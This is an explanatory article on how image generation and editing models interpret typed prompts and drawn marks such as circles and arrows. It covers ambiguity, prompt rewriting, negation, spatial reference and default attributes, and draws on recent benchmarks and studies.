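# Whether image models read written and drawn instructions as users mean them

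## Intent, instruction and reading

Generative image models produce or change pictures according to instructions, which for years people gave almost entirely by typing. Newer systems also accept drawn instructions. A user can circle an object in a photograph, add an arrow or sketch a rough shape, and send the marked picture with or without a typed request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Whether an image matches what its user wanted depends on two steps that are easy to confuse, working out what the user means and then drawing it.

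Take a photograph of a desk with two lamps, one on the left and one on the right. The user types "make the lamp bigger" and draws an upward arrow beside the left lamp. At least four edits fit:

- enlarge the left lamp, keeping its proportions;
- stretch the left lamp taller without making it wider;
- move the left lamp up;
- enlarge the right lamp, perhaps because the arrow beside its neighbour shows the height it should reach.

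The *intent* is the change or picture the user wants. The *instruction* is everything the user gives the system to convey it: typed words, marks on the image, or both. The *reading* is the system's interpretation of the instruction. An instruction can have several possible readings, and only the user can say which one matches the intent. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann et al., 2026) describes the difficulty as two-sided, because users do not know how the model interprets their words and the system lacks information about what they want.

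### The kinds of model involved

A *text-to-image model* makes a new picture from words alone. One common design is diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts with noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a numerical encoding of the text. Autoregressive models instead build the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it. Many recent systems combine the two designs.

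An *image editor* starts from an existing picture. *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey by Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the task as turning a source image and a text instruction into an edited image, and divides it into 21 kinds of edit. The survey lists size adjustment and position adjustment separately, so enlarging the left lamp and moving it up count as different kinds of edit, although the same instruction could lead to either.

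Their definition does not cover the arrow, but some commercial editors now accept drawn marks. One example in OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* uses a photograph of a kitchen and a transparent overlay with a red circle around a striped vase. The typed prompt asks for the circled vase to become cobalt blue and for the circle to be removed, and both versions of the model did this. This is an easy case, because the circle only identifies the object and the words describe the whole change. The arrow beside the lamp could be identifying the object or describing the change.

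A *region mask* is an older way to show a model where to make a change. The user brushes over part of the picture and types what should appear there, and the model fills the region to suit both the text and the surrounding pixels, a process known as inpainting. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and drawn instructions in a study with designers. In its typed baseline, users brushed over an area and then typed an instruction such as "add a knitted beanie". A mask over the left lamp would all but rule out the right one, but it would not show whether the left lamp should grow, stretch or move. Not every model treats a mask as a hard boundary. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a user quotes the company's documentation for the older GPT-Image-1, which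 describes the mask as guidance whose exact shape the model may not follow.

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and can describe or reason about them, usually in text. In many editing systems, one of these models turns the user's instruction and picture into a written request for the image generator. Other systems use a unified model, which both answers in text and produces images.

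### Ambiguity and underspecification

An instruction is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings. The lamp instruction is ambiguous about both which lamp to change and what should happen to it. An instruction is *underspecified* when it has one meaning but leaves out details that the model must fill in. For example, "enlarge the left lamp and keep its proportions", typed without a drawing, has one meaning, but it doesn't specify whether the lamp should grow by a tenth or double in size, whether its light should reach further across the desk, or what should happen to any pencil that ends up under the wider base. A rough test is how the user would react to a picture that came out differently. A user who says "that's not what I meant" probably gave an ambiguous instruction, while one who says "fine, but a bit smaller" gave an underspecified one.

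Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the picture as well as the words. "Make the lamp bigger" is clear enough when there is only one lamp on the desk. *IRIS* (2026) found similar ambiguity in questions about images. Ten participants each wrote a question for each of 50 pictures, and two of them asked about a mug in a picture with two mugs without making clear which one they meant. The researchers wanted ambiguous questions for 40 of the pictures, so the study cannot show how often people write them unprompted.

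In *Editor's Choice*, Ventura, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measure how much an instruction leaves the model to decide by the size of the set of visibly distinct edits that would satisfy it for a given image. The measure therefore depends on the picture as well as the text. They separate what to edit from how to edit it, and ask whether most observers would pick the same target and expect the same change. Their main example is an instruction to make a dog look as if it has just come back from a long rainy trip. Wet fur would satisfy it, and so would a bathtub or an umbrella.

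The number of results an instruction permits does not distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. The dog instruction has one meaning and many acceptable results. "Make the lamp bigger" also permits many results, but this user would reject most of them. Even an instruction at the explicit end of the scale leaves something open. For "turn the toy green", Ventura and colleagues treated small differences in hue as negligible. Underspecification is therefore a matter of degree, and not every missing detail is a fault in the instruction.

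Researchers who study AI agents use the same terms somewhat differently. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks for such agents, defines ambiguity in much the same way, as several valid interpretations that lead to different answers. Its definition of underspecification is stricter: the request lacks information that anyone would need to complete the task. An image model rarely gets stuck like that, because it fills in whatever is missing. OpenAI demonstrates this in its prompting guide with a prompt for a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship, which leaves the trophy, uniforms and lettering to the model. Both of the resulting pictures fit the prompt, but the trophy had a crown at the lowest planning setting and a laurel wreath at the medium setting, where the shirts also gained crests.

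A single prompt can be both ambiguous and incomplete. In OpenAI's *Image generation*, a page of developer documentation, a sample request asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". Grammatically, either animal could be wearing the scarf. OpenAI passes such requests through a language model that rewrites them before the image model draws. In the sample rewrite, the otter wears the scarf and the picture has a "warm, heartwarming style", which the request never mentioned. Developers can inspect the rewrite in a field of the response, one of the few places where they can see part of how a commercial system interprets a prompt.

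### The reading as a choice among possible intents

One way to think about a reading is as a bet. The system faces several candidate intents, each with some probability in the light of the instruction and the picture, and it acts on the most probable one:

reading = the intent with the highest P(intent | instruction)

The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that the user has a certain intent, given the instruction. That probability depends on how often people want such a change and how likely someone who wanted it would be to give this instruction. A user who wanted to move the lamp would seldom type "bigger", and one who wanted the right lamp enlarged would seldom draw beside the left one, so the instruction makes both of those intents less likely.

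Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability that the user wants the left lamp enlarged is 0.5, stretched 0.2 or moved up 0.2, and that the probability that they want the right lamp enlarged is 0.1. Enlarging the left lamp is the best guess, but if the figures are accurate, it will be wrong for half of the users who send exactly this instruction. Some misreadings therefore come from the instruction and not from any defect in the system. Without the arrow, the two lamps would be about equally likely. Adding it makes the left lamp the clear favourite, but also makes stretching and moving plausible readings, though the typed words hardly suggest them.

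The formula summarises a system's behaviour. Most image models don't explicitly list candidates, but Wen and colleagues built a system that comes close. Their language model represents a spread of complete intents compatible with what the user has specified so far, and the spread narrows as the user specifies more. For example, a request for "an app icon for hiking" could still mean mountains, boots, backpacks or trails.

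It also assumes that the user already has an intent. Some users have a finished picture in mind before they type anything, but others form their intent as they work. Wen and colleagues found that guided choices helped people discover preferences they could not at first put into words, and Park and colleagues describe designers adjusting images towards an "evolving vision". If the user of the lamp photograph has not decided how big the lamp should be, no size can be a misreading. The user may realise that double the size is too big only after seeing it.

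### Misreading and execution error

A *misreading* is a reading that differs from the user's intent. Suppose the user wants the left lamp enlarged, but the system reads the arrow as a command to move it. The lamp ends up hanging above the desk, though it may be well drawn. An *execution error* occurs when the system reads the instruction correctly but produces a wrong image. For example, the system correctly reads the arrow as a command to enlarge the left lamp, but the editor leaves the lamp at its old size, or enlarges it but also changes the colour of the shade.

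The finished image may not show whether the system misread the instruction or failed to carry it out. Suppose a user wants the left lamp enlarged, and it comes back taller but no wider. The system may have read the instruction as "stretch", or it may have read it correctly as "enlarge" and got the proportions wrong. The difference matters because rewording the instruction can correct a misreading but does little for an editor that cannot scale a lamp.

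*DARS* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two poor edits from a two-part system. A vision-language model, the planner, turns the instruction into a written plan, and a diffusion model, the renderer, uses the plan to produce the edited image. In one edit, the plan captures the request reasonably well, but the renderer fails to carry it out. In the other, the renderer faithfully follows a plan that suits the instruction poorly. The renderer receives the source image and the plan but not the user's own words, so anyone can read the plan to see what instructions the renderer was given.

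Another approach is to give an editor instructions that are already known to be right. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which a vision-language model inspects a faulty generated picture and writes a correction for an editor to apply. They then kept the pictures and the editor the same but replaced the model's corrections with ones compiled from a benchmark's record of what each picture lacked, such as two more handbags to make four. On 1,324 faulty pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, the vision-language model's corrections repaired 226 and the compiled ones repaired 512. Better instructions helped, but 812 pictures remained faulty even with the compiled corrections, as did 435 of 644 from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

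Some of those errors may come from reading rather than execution, since an editor that adds no handbags may have misread the request or failed to draw them. The figures are better taken as an upper limit on execution errors, for one open editor and as measured by an automatic detector.

In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question twice, once for a text answer and once for an image ("Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him"). On questions of world knowledge, the open model Bagel was right in text but wrong in the image for about 36% of items, and the reverse was true for about 6%. This looks like good evidence of execution errors, and *GIR-Bench* (2025) offers an explanation: a model may work out the correct answer, but the part that draws may not receive it or follow it. *GRADE*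 (2026), a benchmark of edits to scientific and technical images, has a separate error class for cases where the plan is correct but the final image does not follow it.

Bagel showed the opposite pattern on instruction-following items, getting about 29% right only in the picture and about 13% right only in text. So a model's description of an edit, whether right or wrong, does not prove how it will read the instruction when it draws.

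Repeated sampling can also help show whether an error comes from the planner or the renderer. Cao and colleagues sample four plans for each instruction and four pictures for each plan, and a separate model scores all sixteen results. If the scores vary mainly between plans, the result depends mostly on the plan; if they vary among pictures from the same plan, the drawing is unstable. This method agreed with GPT-5's labels of planner and renderer problems in 86% of cases, though those labels came from a model rather than from people. The method can also miss a mistake that all four plans share. If every plan for the desk photograph calls for moving the lamp up, the plans don't vary and the misreading goes unnoticed.

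## How an image model turns words and marks into a request

A system that accepts drawings has to put an arrow or a circle into a form that its image model can use. One option is to translate the marks into a sentence, as Park and colleagues did in the prototype for their study of designers. In *VibeEdit*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead trained an image editor that receives the marks themselves.

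### Translating marks into a sentence

Park and colleagues' prototype first packed all the user's input, which could include typed text, pen strokes on the picture and a brushed region mask, into a structured message. A vision-language model then interpreted the message and wrote a description of the change. This model was GPT-4 for drawings alone and GPT-4o for drawings combined with typed text. Finally, an image model used the description to produce the edited picture.

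The choice of image model depended on how the instruction was read. The prototype sent requests for new objects to GPT-Image-1 and most others to FLUX.1 Kontext Pro, an image-editing model from Black Forest Labs. FLUX took 10 to 15 seconds and GPT-Image-1 about 45, but the two design students who compared them in a pilot preferred the look of GPT-Image-1's pictures. A wrong reading could therefore also send the picture to the less suitable model. OpenAI shut down GPT-Image-1 on October 23, 2026, so nobody can now rerun the prototype exactly as it was.

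To reduce misreadings of ambiguous shorthand, Park and colleagues limited the vision-language model to seven kinds of edit:

- add a new object;
- change an object's shape;
- add a pattern;
- copy the pattern of another object;
- change an object's orientation;
- change an object's size;
- move an object.

The model's standing instructions, or *system prompt*, required it to choose exactly one of these types and begin its answer with that type's name. It then had to copy the matching entry from a dictionary of prompts and append anything new from the user's typed text. In the system prompt's example, the dictionary entry is for a wavy pattern on a pillow and the user has typed a request for a swirly one. The merged request is "Add a wavy pattern to the pillow. The pattern is swirly." The model also had to leave out its reasoning, so the image model received no indication when two types seemed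 equally likely.

The sample entry already names both the pillow and the pattern. If the dictionary used in the study was equally specific, a correct reading may have come partly from the dictionary rather than the user's marks.

### What the sentence leaves out

An arrow has a starting point, an end point, a length and an angle. Describing it as "move the chair to the right" keeps only the rough direction. A longer sentence could add that the chair should stop just short of the window, but details can be lost or changed when the arrow is put into words, and again when the image model turns those words back into a position.

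The system prompt contains an example of this problem. It recommends specific requests, such as one for a large yellow sun in the top-left corner "matching the sketch's placement". An image model that receives only the sentence and the clean picture has no sketch to match. Park and colleagues write that the prototype sends the "interpreted intent" to the image model, but they don't specify whether it also sends the marked picture, so the model that drew the sun may or may not have had the sketch.

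Describing a target in words also takes some effort. Zhao and colleagues collected 419 test cases, many showing several similar objects, and had people write a text instruction for each as an alternative to the marks. The instructions averaged 21 words, and those for moving an object averaged 24. In VibeEdit's scheme, a move needs two circles and an arrow, and no words.

Some quantities are hard to put into words, even in a long description. *Text-Vision Co-Instructed Image Editing* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the user wants something to change "slightly" and Qwen-Image-Edit, an open image editor, gets the amount wrong. A drawn line could have shown how far the change should go.

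Other requests do not fit any of the seven types. In the system prompt, an X means the user wants to remove the crossed-out object, but removal is not on the list. A model that follows both rules has to describe a removal under a heading such as "Change size of an object" or "Move an object". Recolouring a wall and turning day into night are not covered either. The model is also allowed to select only one type, which is a problem when a user asks for two different changes at once.

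These gaps probably mattered little in the structured part of the study, where every task belonged to one of the seven types. The restriction may even have helped there by ruling out readings that no participant could have intended. It is more of a concern in the open-ended part, where designers edited their own pictures however they liked. The survey by Zang and colleagues includes 21 kinds of edit, which gives some idea of how much a list of seven leaves out.

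In the example of the desk with two lamps, GPT-4o would have to put "make the lamp bigger" and the upward arrow under one heading. "Change size of an object" fits enlarging either lamp, "Change the shape of an object" fits stretching one, and "Move an object" fits lifting one. The word "bigger" suggests the size heading and the arrow's position suggests the left lamp, so a plausible request is "Change size of an object: make the left lamp bigger".

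That sentence probably identifies the right lamp, but it omits the length of the arrow, which may have been the user's way of showing how tall the lamp should be. It also omits the other possible readings, so nothing in it would lead the image model to stretch the lamp. If GPT-4o chose the heading for moving instead, it would still have to append the typed words, and the image model could receive a request to both lift and enlarge the lamp.

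### Giving the marks to the drawing model

VibeEdit users draw circles, scribbles and arrows on the picture and write short notes beside them. There is no separate box for typed text. Zhao and colleagues built VibeEdit by adapting Qwen-Image-Edit. The marks reach its drawing network by two routes.

The first route handles meaning. It passes the marked photograph through a vision-language encoder, which converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that a network can use. The encoder needs the photograph and marks together because an arrow means little without the object it starts from. Its output represents the content of the marked picture, but people can't read it as a sentence.

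The second route is for layout and appearance. An image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers that preserves where things are and what they look like. It encodes the clean photograph and then, separately, the marks alone on a plain grey background. In symbols:

h = E_VL(A), z_I = E_VAE(I), z_C = E_VAE(C)

Here A is the marked photograph, I is the clean one and C is the grey picture with the marks. E_VL is the vision-language encoder and E_VAE is the image encoder. The drawing network, a diffusion model, receives the encoders' three outputs at every step. The marks are in the same positions on the grey picture as on the photograph, so the network can match a circle to the object underneath it.

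Park and colleagues wrote down what an X means, while VibeEdit learns the meaning of its marks from examples. Zhao and colleagues assembled 1.55 million pairs of pictures, each showing a scene before and after an edit. During training, software drew suitable marks on the "before" picture, varying the shape and thickness of the strokes and the style of the lettering. Training adjusted only a set of added parameters and left both encoders and the original drawing network unchanged.

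To find out which inputs the drawing network needs, Zhao and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a comparison in which researchers remove or change one part of a system at a time. The vision-language encoder received the marked photograph in every version, and only the image encoder's input changed.

| What the image encoder received | Score (%) | Similarity outside the edited area (dB) |
|---|---|---|
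| Clean photograph only | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Marked photograph only | 58.6 | 24.2 |
| Clean photograph and marks, encoded separately | 67.8 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.6 judged each edit by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the edit succeeded, whether it looked good and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The score is the average share of questions that each edit passed. A higher similarity figure means that the pixels outside the edited area are closer to the original. All three versions predate a final round of reinforcement learning, which raised the finished editor's score to 79.9.

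Most of the improvement, about 34 points, came from giving the image encoder the marks in any form. Encoding them separately added another 9 points. In the weakest version, information about the marks could reach the drawing network only through the vision-language encoder, and evidently too little of it did.

Translating marks into sentences can work better than relying on the encoder in the ablation, which had no special training to pick out marks. A good sentence can identify "the second chair from the left", and six open editors that received the clean photograph and a detailed instruction written by a person all scored at least 49.8 on the same test. But the people who wrote those instructions knew the intended edit, while a vision-language model has to work it out from the marks first.

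In Xie and colleagues' system, TV-Edit, the user types an instruction and adds pairs of points, each pair marking a start and a destination. The system records the starts on one otherwise blank map and the destinations on another, using the pair's number, so the third pair appears as a 3 on each map. It joins the first map to the encoded photograph and the second to the noisy picture that will become the result. This gives the network the positions of both what should move and where it should end up.

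Xie and colleagues kept the typed instruction because points alone don't convey enough about the intended edit. In one of their examples, a user draws an upward arrow to open a crocodile's upper jaw. An editor that takes only points moves that part of the picture upward, which deforms the jaw without opening it.

### Why marks turn up in the finished picture

An image-editing model has to copy most of the picture it receives. If the user wants a different chair, the floor, walls and table should stay the same. A red circle drawn on the photograph is one more thing to copy, unless the model recognises it as an instruction. The model can't tell from the pixels alone, since a photograph could contain a red hoop or a road sign. The circle also covers part of the scene, so a model that removes it has to invent what was underneath.

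Encoding the marks separately gives the model a clean photograph to copy from. Zhao and colleagues list leftover marks among the typical errors of the other editors they tested, though they show examples and do not count them. In the ablation, similarity rose from 24.2 to 27.0 decibels, which corresponds to roughly half the squared error per pixel. This gain is consistent with the model copying fewer marks but does not prove it. The version that received only the clean photograph had the lowest similarity of all, although its image encoder had no marks to copy. It may often have changed the wrong part of the picture, so the similarity measure reflects at least one problem besides leftover marks.

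Separate encoding did not remove the need for training on this point, perhaps because the vision-language encoder still sees the marked photograph. Zhao and colleagues made errors count for more wherever the picture contained the edited object or a mark:

weight = 1 + 1.5 × M

M is 1 in those areas and 0 elsewhere, so an error there counts two and a half times as much. The extra weight lowered the score from 66.2 to 64.2 when it covered only those areas, but raised it to 67.8 when the areas were extended by 50 pixels in every direction. One likely reason is that hand-drawn circles are imprecise and an edit often affects the pixels around an object, for instance through its shadow.

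OpenAI also tells developers who use its models to keep the marks separate from the photograph, in a transparent file with the same dimensions. Even so, its sample prompt for the circled vase includes an instruction to remove the circle. OpenAI does not explain how the model encodes the two files, so the model may handle them as VibeEdit does or combine them at a later stage.

For the desk photograph, a VibeEdit user would write "make the lamp bigger" on the picture, next to the arrow. The drawing network would receive the arrow's exact length and position, which the sentence in Park and colleagues' prototype left out. It is doubtful that the network would use them well, because VibeEdit's training covered adding, removing, replacing and moving objects and changing their attributes, but not resizing them. The attributes included colour, material and pattern, and the rules for those examples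 required the object to keep its shape.

Arrows appeared only in the examples of movement, where each one connected a circle around the object to a second circle at its destination. The model would therefore probably treat a single upward arrow as a command to move the lamp, even if the user wants to enlarge it. The arrow would be unusual even as a movement command, because it points into the air and the training examples placed objects on suitable surfaces. This is a prediction from the training data, and Zhao and colleagues did not test such a case. With TV-Edit, the user could type "make the lamp bigger" and drag a point from the top of the left lampshade to the height it should reach.

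### Automatic prompt rewriting

Typed words may also change before the image model receives them. In *automatic prompt rewriting*, a language model expands the user's prompt into a longer, more detailed version, and the image model draws from that. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes such a tool for Imagen, Google's family of text-to-image models. The tool is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3. Google warns that switching it off may reduce the quality of the picture and how closely it matches the prompt.

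The Korean edition of the same guide, Google Cloud's *프롬프트 수정 도구 사용*, shows one rewrite. The user's prompt ends by asking for an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. The rewrite describes a raccoon in a tuxedo with a crisp white shirt and a bow tie, thick swirling brushstrokes, a background of blue, yellow and green, and a light source that casts a dramatic shadow.

Additions like the shadow fill in details the prompt left out, and a user who dislikes one can ask for something else. Rewriting does more damage when the prompt is ambiguous. Once OpenAI's rewrite has given the orange scarf to the otter, nothing in the new prompt indicates that the scarf could have been the cat's. If the user meant the cat, the misreading happened before the image model began drawing, so a better image model would not fix it.

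OpenAI's language model can also choose whether to create a new picture or edit one already in the conversation. Suppose the user has just generated the desk scene and types "make the lamp bigger". If the language model creates a new picture, the user may get a larger lamp on a different desk. Developers can prevent this by specifying whether to create or edit.

If the rewriting model receives only the text of an edit instruction, it cannot detect that the desk has two lamps, and it might add detail to "the lamp" without making clear which one. Venice, an AI service, has its rewriting model analyse the supplied picture before rewriting an edit instruction. Such a model could detect both lamps, though it would still have to select one.

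OpenAI says its system sends the image model additional instructions along with a region mask, and that masking is "entirely prompt-based".

Access to the rewritten prompt varies between services and between the people using them:

- OpenAI returns it to developers who generate pictures through its conversational interface, the Responses API.
- Google returns it to developers only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. In the company's web console, according to the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, users who ask for help with a prompt can read the new version and change it before generating anything.
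- Venice returns it to developers as part of the technical information that accompanies each response.

Google's console is the only one of these that shows the user the text before the picture is generated. Elsewhere, the text goes to the developer's software, and an ordinary user sees it only if the developer chooses to display it.

Drawn instructions are harder to inspect. OpenAI documents the rewritten prompt for the Responses API, but directs developers who want to send marks to the Image API instead. The model plans before it draws, and developers can adjust how much. OpenAI recommends starting with the lowest setting for small edits, because more planning can introduce unwanted changes. According to the same guide, GPT-Image-2.6 does not support reasoning summaries. A developer who sends the desk photograph with an arrow on it therefore has no documented way to find out how the model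 interpreted the arrow.

People who use ChatGPT directly can also draw on pictures. i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 delivers sharper details, faster generation and precise editing* lists Markup and Comment among the tools that appear when a user edits an image. Unless ChatGPT shows users how it interpreted a mark such as an arrow, they have to judge from the finished picture whether the interpretation was right.

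## Why written instructions are misread

An image model can misread a typed instruction even when the picture has no marks on it. Sometimes the words or grammar allow two meanings. Sometimes the wording is clear to people but the model handles it badly, as often happens with "without". In other cases, the instruction leaves out something that the model then has to invent.

### Words with two senses

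A prompt for a crane beside a lake could produce a bird or a machine. *Follow the Flow* (2025) lists "crane", "bat" and "bow" among the words that cause trouble, and notes that image models often default to the most common sense. The rest of the prompt doesn't always show which sense is meant, since a gentleman wearing a bow in the forest might have a bow tie or a weapon over his shoulder. Some users also want the less likely sense, such as baseball bats flying over a stadium.

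The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the ambiguous word with one for the sense the user had chosen and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. A vision-language model judged that 95% of the resulting pictures showed the chosen sense. The image model could evidently draw either sense, so most of its original mistakes probably came from misreading the word, not from failing to draw what it meant.

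A model can also draw both meanings of an ambiguous word when the user meant only one. For example, "palm" can produce a hand and a tree in the same picture. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) attributes this to CLIP, a network that many diffusion models use to turn a prompt into numbers.

### Grouping and reference

A sentence made of perfectly clear words can still have two structures. In a picture of "an elephant and a bird flying", the elephant could be in the air or standing on the ground. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, built an early benchmark from prompts like this one. It has 1,200 prompts with 4,690 possible interpretations between them, and most of the prompts belong to six types:

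| Source of the problem | Example | Possible pictures | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a "with" phrase belongs to | The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate | She carries the plate, or it is on the shelf | 74 |
| Who performs an action | The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake | Either child holds the cake | 243 |
| How far an adjective reaches | The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird | The bird is red, or some other colour | 127 |
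| What "it" refers to | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red | Either animal is red | 21 |
| Missing words | The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat. | The wolf eats both, or the cat joins the wolf | 45 |
| Unstated identity | An image of a doctor | A doctor of any gender, age or skin colour | 355 |

The other 335 prompts are longer versions, combinations and miscellaneous cases. The first five types are ambiguous, while the doctor prompt is only underspecified.

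Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave a language model six examples, one of each type, and had it write a clarifying question for every prompt. A person working from one of the listed interpretations answered the question if it was useful, and the researchers added the answer to the prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E and an open model, DALL-E Mega, drew four pictures from each version of the prompt. An automatic question-answering model then checked whether the pictures showed the intended scene, and crowd workers checked 400 of them.

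Overall, the clarified prompts produced more pictures that matched the intended interpretation, though they may have made results worse for "with" phrases. The models also did badly on the missing-word prompts, which called for several characters interacting in complicated ways. Clarifying a prompt could not help a model that was unable to draw the scene. The questions were also sensitive to small changes in wording. For one sentence, replacing "ladybug" with "giraffe" turned a useless question into a useful one.

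This work is now mainly of historical interest, because its language models were tiny by current standards and newer systems that ask clarifying questions use much stronger ones. The study also could not test whether a system can tell when to ask, because every prompt in the benchmark needed clarification.

References to objects cause more trouble in editing, where the picture may contain several objects that fit the description. On the desk with two lamps, even "the lamp by the book" is ambiguous if each lamp has a book beside it. Zang and colleagues classify picking out the right object in a complex scene as an advanced editing task, separate from basic ones such as removal and recolouring.

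### Whose left?

Direction words such as "left" depend on a point of view. *FoREST* (2025) distinguishes three: the observer's, that of an object with its own front and back, and a fixed one such as the compass. If a car faces the viewer, "a dog to the left of the car" could mean the dog is on the left side of the picture or on the car's own left, which is the right side of the picture.

Models also make this mistake when the prompt specifies the point of view. In an example from *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the prompt specified chopsticks in a man's left hand and a spoon in his right. The picture shows him facing the viewer with the chopsticks in his right hand, on the left of the picture.

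To measure the problem, they wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, one from the viewer's position and the other from an object's. All 22 models did worse with the object's directions, and average accuracy fell from 26.5% to 15.4%. Three families of commercial models show how much has changed between versions:

| Model | Viewer's directions (%) | Object's directions (%) |
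|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 33.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 68.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 40.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 52.0 | 29.5 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 44.3 | 23.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 64.1 | 44.3 |

The newer models are much better at both kinds of prompt, but most of OpenAI's improvement seems to come from generally better layout. GPT-Image-1 kept 51% of its accuracy when directions were given from the object's point of view, and GPT-Image-2 kept 56%. Seedream improved more, from 52% to 69%. A picture also had to show the object facing the right way, so some failures are errors in drawing rather than reading. Those errors should affect both prompts in a pair, so the difference between the two columns is better evidence of misreading than either column alone.

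Gu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to state where things should appear in the picture. Even with a second model rejecting rewrites that didn't help, average accuracy on the object's directions rose only from 25.0% to 29.2%. Their tests predate GPT Image 2.5, which OpenAI released on September 8, 2026, according to PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos*.

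### Vague amounts

If a user asks for a portrait to be "a bit softer", the model could blur the skin, reduce the contrast or soften the edges of the shadows. Any of these changes can be too strong or too weak. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) reports that "look better" and "add some style" had no effect in one open editor, while "make the sky louder" removed a cloud.

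People who ask others to edit their pictures rarely give technical details. In *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 960 posts from four online editing communities. In the two communities devoted to requests, 99% and 100% of requests named no editing tool, and none gave both a tool and its settings.

The researchers then tested how well AI agents judge how much to change an image. The agents worked in ordinary editing software, so the results apply only indirectly to models that generate pictures. When the instructions gave the tools and exact settings, every model that edited by writing programs, except the smallest, passed 99 to 100% of the tasks. When the agents instead saw a picture of the desired result and a list of the tools, the best one passed 19% by writing programs and 33% by using the software's menus and sliders.

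Vague wording cannot explain those failures, because the agents were given the target picture. They had trouble judging amounts by eye. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol the measured difference between the two pictures raised its pass rate from 17% to 47%. The two commercial models could make four attempts but almost always stopped after one. Their pass rates more than doubled when the researchers made them compare their result with the target. A user who types "a bit softer" gives a system far less information than a target picture does.

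### Negation

Image models often draw a lamp even when the prompt clearly asks for "a desk without a lamp." *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), the source of this example, compares such prompts with versions that ask for the object. In 8 to 19% of comparisons, the model drew the unwanted object under both prompts. In another 9 to 25%, it only partly suppressed the object. Most of the remaining cases were too faint to classify, so the true failure rate could be higher. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were more sensitive to negation than the open models but still scored poorly.

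In more than 450,000 evaluations, the researchers found essentially no cases where a model reversed the two prompts by putting a lamp only on the desk that should have had none. The models seem to give "without" too little weight relative to "lamp", rather than reading it as "with", perhaps because the captions they learn from mostly mention things that are in the picture.

Negated colours cause even more trouble. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open model configurations with prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". A cup had to appear in both cases, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out. Average accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompts were negated, although nine of the benchmark's ten colours would have satisfied a negated prompt.

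For distance, the score fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%. A model that ignored the wording and placed the objects at random could also score about the same on both versions, so the small drop doesn't show that the models understood "not far from". Of all the benchmark's failures, 41.5% showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

Elfatairy and colleagues also gave the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation, but the model's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Users will probably get better results by describing what they want, such as a blue cup. This is harder when they want something left out. Asking for "a bare desk" avoids mentioning an unwanted lamp, but the model may also leave out books and pencils the user wanted.

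### Details nobody mentioned

An image model has to draw a refrigerator in some colour, even if the prompt doesn't name one, so it supplies a colour based on patterns it learned in training. People who caption photographs of white refrigerators seldom mention the colour, so the model probably learns to associate the word "refrigerator" on its own with white.

*DIMCIM* (2025) found this pattern in LDM 2.1, an older diffusion model. The model drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt specified none, but could draw them in many colours on request. The researchers also examined a model whose training data they knew. The variety in its default images was closely related to the variety in that data, though in some cases more examples of an attribute did not make it appear more often.

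When a prompt omits a detail, the typical choice is often a good guess. Someone who wanted a green refrigerator would probably have said so, so their silence is some evidence for white. This reasoning fails when users omit a detail because it seems obvious to them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a wedding cake, which a model may always draw as tall, tiered and white. A user from a place where wedding cakes look different may not think to describe one. Similarly, the prompt "a doctor" may consistently produce a man in a white coat.

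Stating a detail in the prompt usually helps. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that models did better when the prompt specified a person's characteristics, for instance with the word "firewoman". It also found that attempts to build in variety can go too far, as when Adobe Firefly added diversity that was implausible for the historical or cultural setting.

But a strong default can override an explicit request. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each scene: one that left a characteristic open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. Qwen-Image, an open model, drew the stereotype in 52% of the pictures from open prompts and the opposite in 5%. The 52% doesn't describe prompts in general, because the researchers started with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 in which this model leaned towards the stereotype.

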